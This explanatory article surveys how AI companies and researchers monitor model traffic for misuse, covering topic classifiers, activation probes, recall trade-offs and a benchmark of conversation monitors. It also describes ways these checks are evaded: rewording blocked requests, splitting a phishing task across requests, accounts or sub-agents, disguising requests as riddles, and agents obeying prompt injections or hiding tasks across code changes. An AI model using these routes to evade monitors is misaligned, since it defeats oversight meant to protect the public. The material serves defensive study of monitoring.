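OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a two-tier monitor for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks that scans the messages in all conversations. The first tier is a set of fast classifiers that check whether a message concerns one of these subjects. Some read text and others read the model's activations, and a flag from any of them triggers the second tier. This is a reasoning model that compares the answer with a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk category.

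Anthropic's small model and probe are designed to detect harmful exchanges, whereas OpenAI's first tier flags requests by subject. A student revising for a virology exam and someone planning an attack should therefore both reach the reasoning model. The share of traffic escalated depends on how much people talk about biology and computer security, and hardly at all on the amount of misuse. A subject is usually easier to recognise than an intention, but it can still be disguised. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a request for a way to make hydrochloric acid is written as a riddle about "winter's breath", "sun's fire" and "sea's gift".

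For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's activations as it writes. If the classifiers detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to block it. A false alarm then delays the response instead of blocking it. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ.

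The design has grown over about a year. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI switched on its safeguards against severe biological harm as a precaution when it released the model in August 2025, although it had no definitive proof that GPT-5 could help a novice cause such harm. At that time, the topic filter covered only biology, according to a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote. OpenAI added the activation classifiers in 2026 with GPT-5.6.

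For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported an early recall of 93.5% on key prompts that red-teamers wrote while attempting six tasks related to novel biological threats. This figure covers the safeguards together, so the topic filter's own recall could be higher. People can reword a blocked request. If each of ten rewordings had an independent 6.5% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 49% of the time. OpenAI argues that a serious attacker needs tailored help at many steps, and that frequent refusals and bans would get in the way. That argument depends on tracking accounts as well as scoring requests.

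Outside tests give some idea of the balance between catching harm and refusing honest users. OpenAI cites a test by the biosecurity group SecureBio in which GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%, so refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. These figures include refusals by the model itself.

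A later test shows why classifiers outside the model can help. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers the version that OpenAI released in November. In a test on evading screening, an early variant rarely refused requests when the system-level biology classifiers were switched off. Variants with all production safeguards refused every request, so the classifiers were probably blocking requests that the model would have answered. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

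### Supervised classifiers and behavioural anomalies

The first stages that Anthropic and OpenAI describe are supervised classifiers, as are the Gemini and Iris probes. Anthropic trained its probe on about a quarter of the examples it used for its separate classifiers, and a larger classifier supplied graded labels. OpenAI gives less detail about how it trains its topic filter, but a model that sorts messages by subject must learn or receive a definition of each subject. Neither company describes a first stage that learns only what ordinary requests look like.

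Labelled examples seem worth collecting for companies that can do so. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, its open model that reasons directly from a written policy. It also warned that gpt-oss-safeguard can take a lot of time and computation, which is a good reason to run a fast classifier first.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, runs its checks on prompts in parallel. It also compares the cost of a session with the 95th percentile for the same account, a simple form of anomaly detection on metadata. If that percentile were the threshold, an account with a steady 10,000 sessions a month would produce about 500 flags a month. Many of those would probably be long but legitimate jobs, while a short harmful request would cost too little to stand out.

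The job site Indeed has used an Isolation Forest on live traffic to detect automated job applications. This task suits the method better than screening requests to an AI system does, because a program that applies for jobs in bulk tends to behave differently from a person. Finding unusual behaviour is therefore close to finding automated applications.

Anthropic says it set its small model's threshold to catch "the vast majority" of attacks from internal red-teaming, but gives no percentage. OpenAI describes its two tiers without giving an escalation rate or a cost. Neither company reports how much real misuse its first stage misses, which would require checking a large sample of the requests it lets through. If 100 requests in a million were harmful, even a perfect review of 100,000 passed requests would find at most about ten.

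These accounts also don't compare a classifier with an anomaly detector on the same traffic. Companies may use methods they don't disclose. OpenAI, for example, withholds details of its safeguards that could help attackers.

### Harmful tasks in ordinary parts

A person can split a harmful task into requests that each look like ordinary work. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls this a decomposition attack. In one of its examples, a user asks an AI agent to look up a company's staff portal, draft an email from its IT department, open an email account, send the email to employees and save the replies in a spreadsheet. The early requests could come from any office, but the user then has the agent log in to the portal with the passwords from the replies.

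In the notation of Pramod and colleagues, where h is the harmful goal, m the latest message and τ the conversation before it,

P(h | m) ≈ 0, but P(h | τ, m) → 1.

A better score for m alone cannot fix this, because the missing information is in τ. Suppose a screen has a 1% false-positive rate and a harmful task consists of seven requests that score like ordinary ones. The chance that the screen flags at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%, the same as for a harmless conversation of seven requests. Adding up anomaly scores over the conversation would help only if the individual requests were at least slightly unusual.

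OpenAI's threat model includes this problem, where a user combines permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. The company uses signals from an account's whole behaviour to decide whether to monitor the account more closely, restrict what the model will do for it, or ban it. It has also widened the context its monitors see for accounts it considers high-risk. Companies that build on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole application.

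This works only where the operator can connect the requests. For example, OpenAI's separate monitor for misbehaving agents can't link some requests that arrive without a lasting conversation identifier, so it can't reconstruct the full run or pause it. A misuse monitor would have the same problem with such traffic.

Someone with several accounts can also send each part from a different one. If 200 accounts send five requests each, every account looks like a light user's, despite the total of 1,000 requests. An operator could look for shared payment details, network addresses or timing, but this could also link unrelated students who share a university building's network address and a deadline. Detectors that compare requests with one another, such as T3, are of little use when the accounts send different parts of one task, because the parts need not resemble each other.

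AI agents make this kind of splitting easy to automate. Pramod and colleagues describe an orchestrating agent that gives each part to a different sub-agent, so that no sub-agent's record shows the goal. They recommend watching the orchestrator's record, which contains all the parts. But if the orchestrator runs on another company's model, the operator of the sub-agents sees only the separate parts.

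### Testing monitors on whole conversations

The benchmark contains about 6,200 records of conversations between a user, an agent and its tools. Its main set of split tasks has 582 harmful and 583 harmless conversations. The harmful ones have a median of seven sub-requests. Another part contains prompt injections, and the agent obeys 1,881 of them and ignores 947. The language model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's messages and the tools' outputs.

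Monitors read each conversation as it unfolded and scored how suspicious it was from 1 to 10. Pramod and colleagues measured recall with at most 10% of harmless conversations flagged. They also measured how often the first flag came between the agent's first commitment to a harmful act and the action that completes the goal. In the 72-message phishing example, this window runs from message 25, where the agent sets out to send the email, to message 68, where it mails the stolen data to the attacker.

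The table gives results for four ways of using Gemma 4 as a monitor.

| What the monitor judges | AUROC, split tasks | Recall, split tasks | Flag in time, split tasks | AUROC, injections | Recall, injections | Flag in time, injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, read alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | – | – |
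| The agent's latest action, with the whole conversation as context | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Suspicious quotations that another step extracts | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Context raised recall on split tasks from 78% to about 95%. The monitor without context still did fairly well, probably because it read the agent's actions. Logging in with a stolen password looks suspicious even if the user's earlier requests did not. A screen that reads only the user's messages would miss some of this evidence.

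On injections, judging the intent of the whole conversation separated harmful cases from harmless ones no better than chance, and the lowest false-positive rate it could reach was 63%. This is because both kinds of case contain the same malicious instructions, and they differ only in whether the agent follows them. No check of the input alone can tell them apart, though an operator may still want to know about a failed injection.

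Most of the badly timed flags on split tasks were early. Counting flags up to four messages before the window as timely raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors examined. Stopping an agent too early disrupts honest work, but an early flag does much less harm if it only triggers a closer check. The published timing figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test conversations. Setting them on separate data lowered Gemma's share of timely flags on split tasks by about 12 points.

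The monitors also flagged conversations in which no harm occurred. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. When judging the agent's actions, most of the ten models they tried as monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals. This might be acceptable if the operator wants to investigate the user, but it wastes effort if the aim is to stop the agent.

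Monitoring real traffic would be harder. At the 10% limit, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would have to check up to 100,000 of them. One model wrote all the agents' messages, and language models labelled the first harmful step. When 40 conversations were labelled twice this way, the two labels fell on the same message only 67.5% of the time. The main results also don't include attackers who adapt to the monitor. Pramod and colleagues cite a study in which agents spread a hidden task over several code changes. Only a monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught them, and showing a monitor more history was not enough.

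### The cost of re-reading a conversation

A monitor that reads the whole conversation after every message reads the first message again and again. With N messages of L tokens each, it reads

L + 2L + … + NL = L × N(N + 1)/2 tokens.

If a monitor re-reads the whole conversation with each new message, the total number of tokens it processes grows with the square of the conversation's length. For 72 messages of 200 tokens, a monitor that reads each message once processes 14,400 tokens, while one that re-reads everything processes 525,600, or 36.5 times as many. Doubling the conversation to 144 messages doubles the first total and nearly quadruples the second, to about 2.1 million.

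A monitor's output tokens add to its cost. Pramod and colleagues averaged five scores per check for the models they ran themselves, which multiplies the output tokens by five. Asking for step-by-step reasoning makes each reply ten to a hundred or more times longer.

An operator can use fewer tokens by checking less often. Reading the 72-message conversation only after every tenth message would take 56,000 tokens, about a ninth of what checking after every message would take. But a harmful act could then go unnoticed for up to nine messages, and the last two messages would never be checked. The median window for a timely flag was ten messages for split tasks and only two for injections, so this schedule would often be too slow for injections.

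A monitor can re-read text with less computation if it caches its earlier work on that text. Cunningham and colleagues use caching to judge an answer repeatedly as it grows. A monitor can also carry forward a short summary or an internal state, as the Iris probe does, so that its total computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation. But a summary may leave out a detail that becomes important only later, such as the purpose of an email account opened 20 messages earlier.

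Smaller models cost less per token. On split tasks, monitors that read the whole conversation kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 even with a 2-billion-parameter model. On injections, the AUROC of the monitor that judged the agent's actions fell from 0.98 with 27 billion parameters to 0.81 with 2 billion. A small model could therefore check long conversations for signs of a split task, but an agent that reads emails or web pages from strangers would need a stronger monitor.
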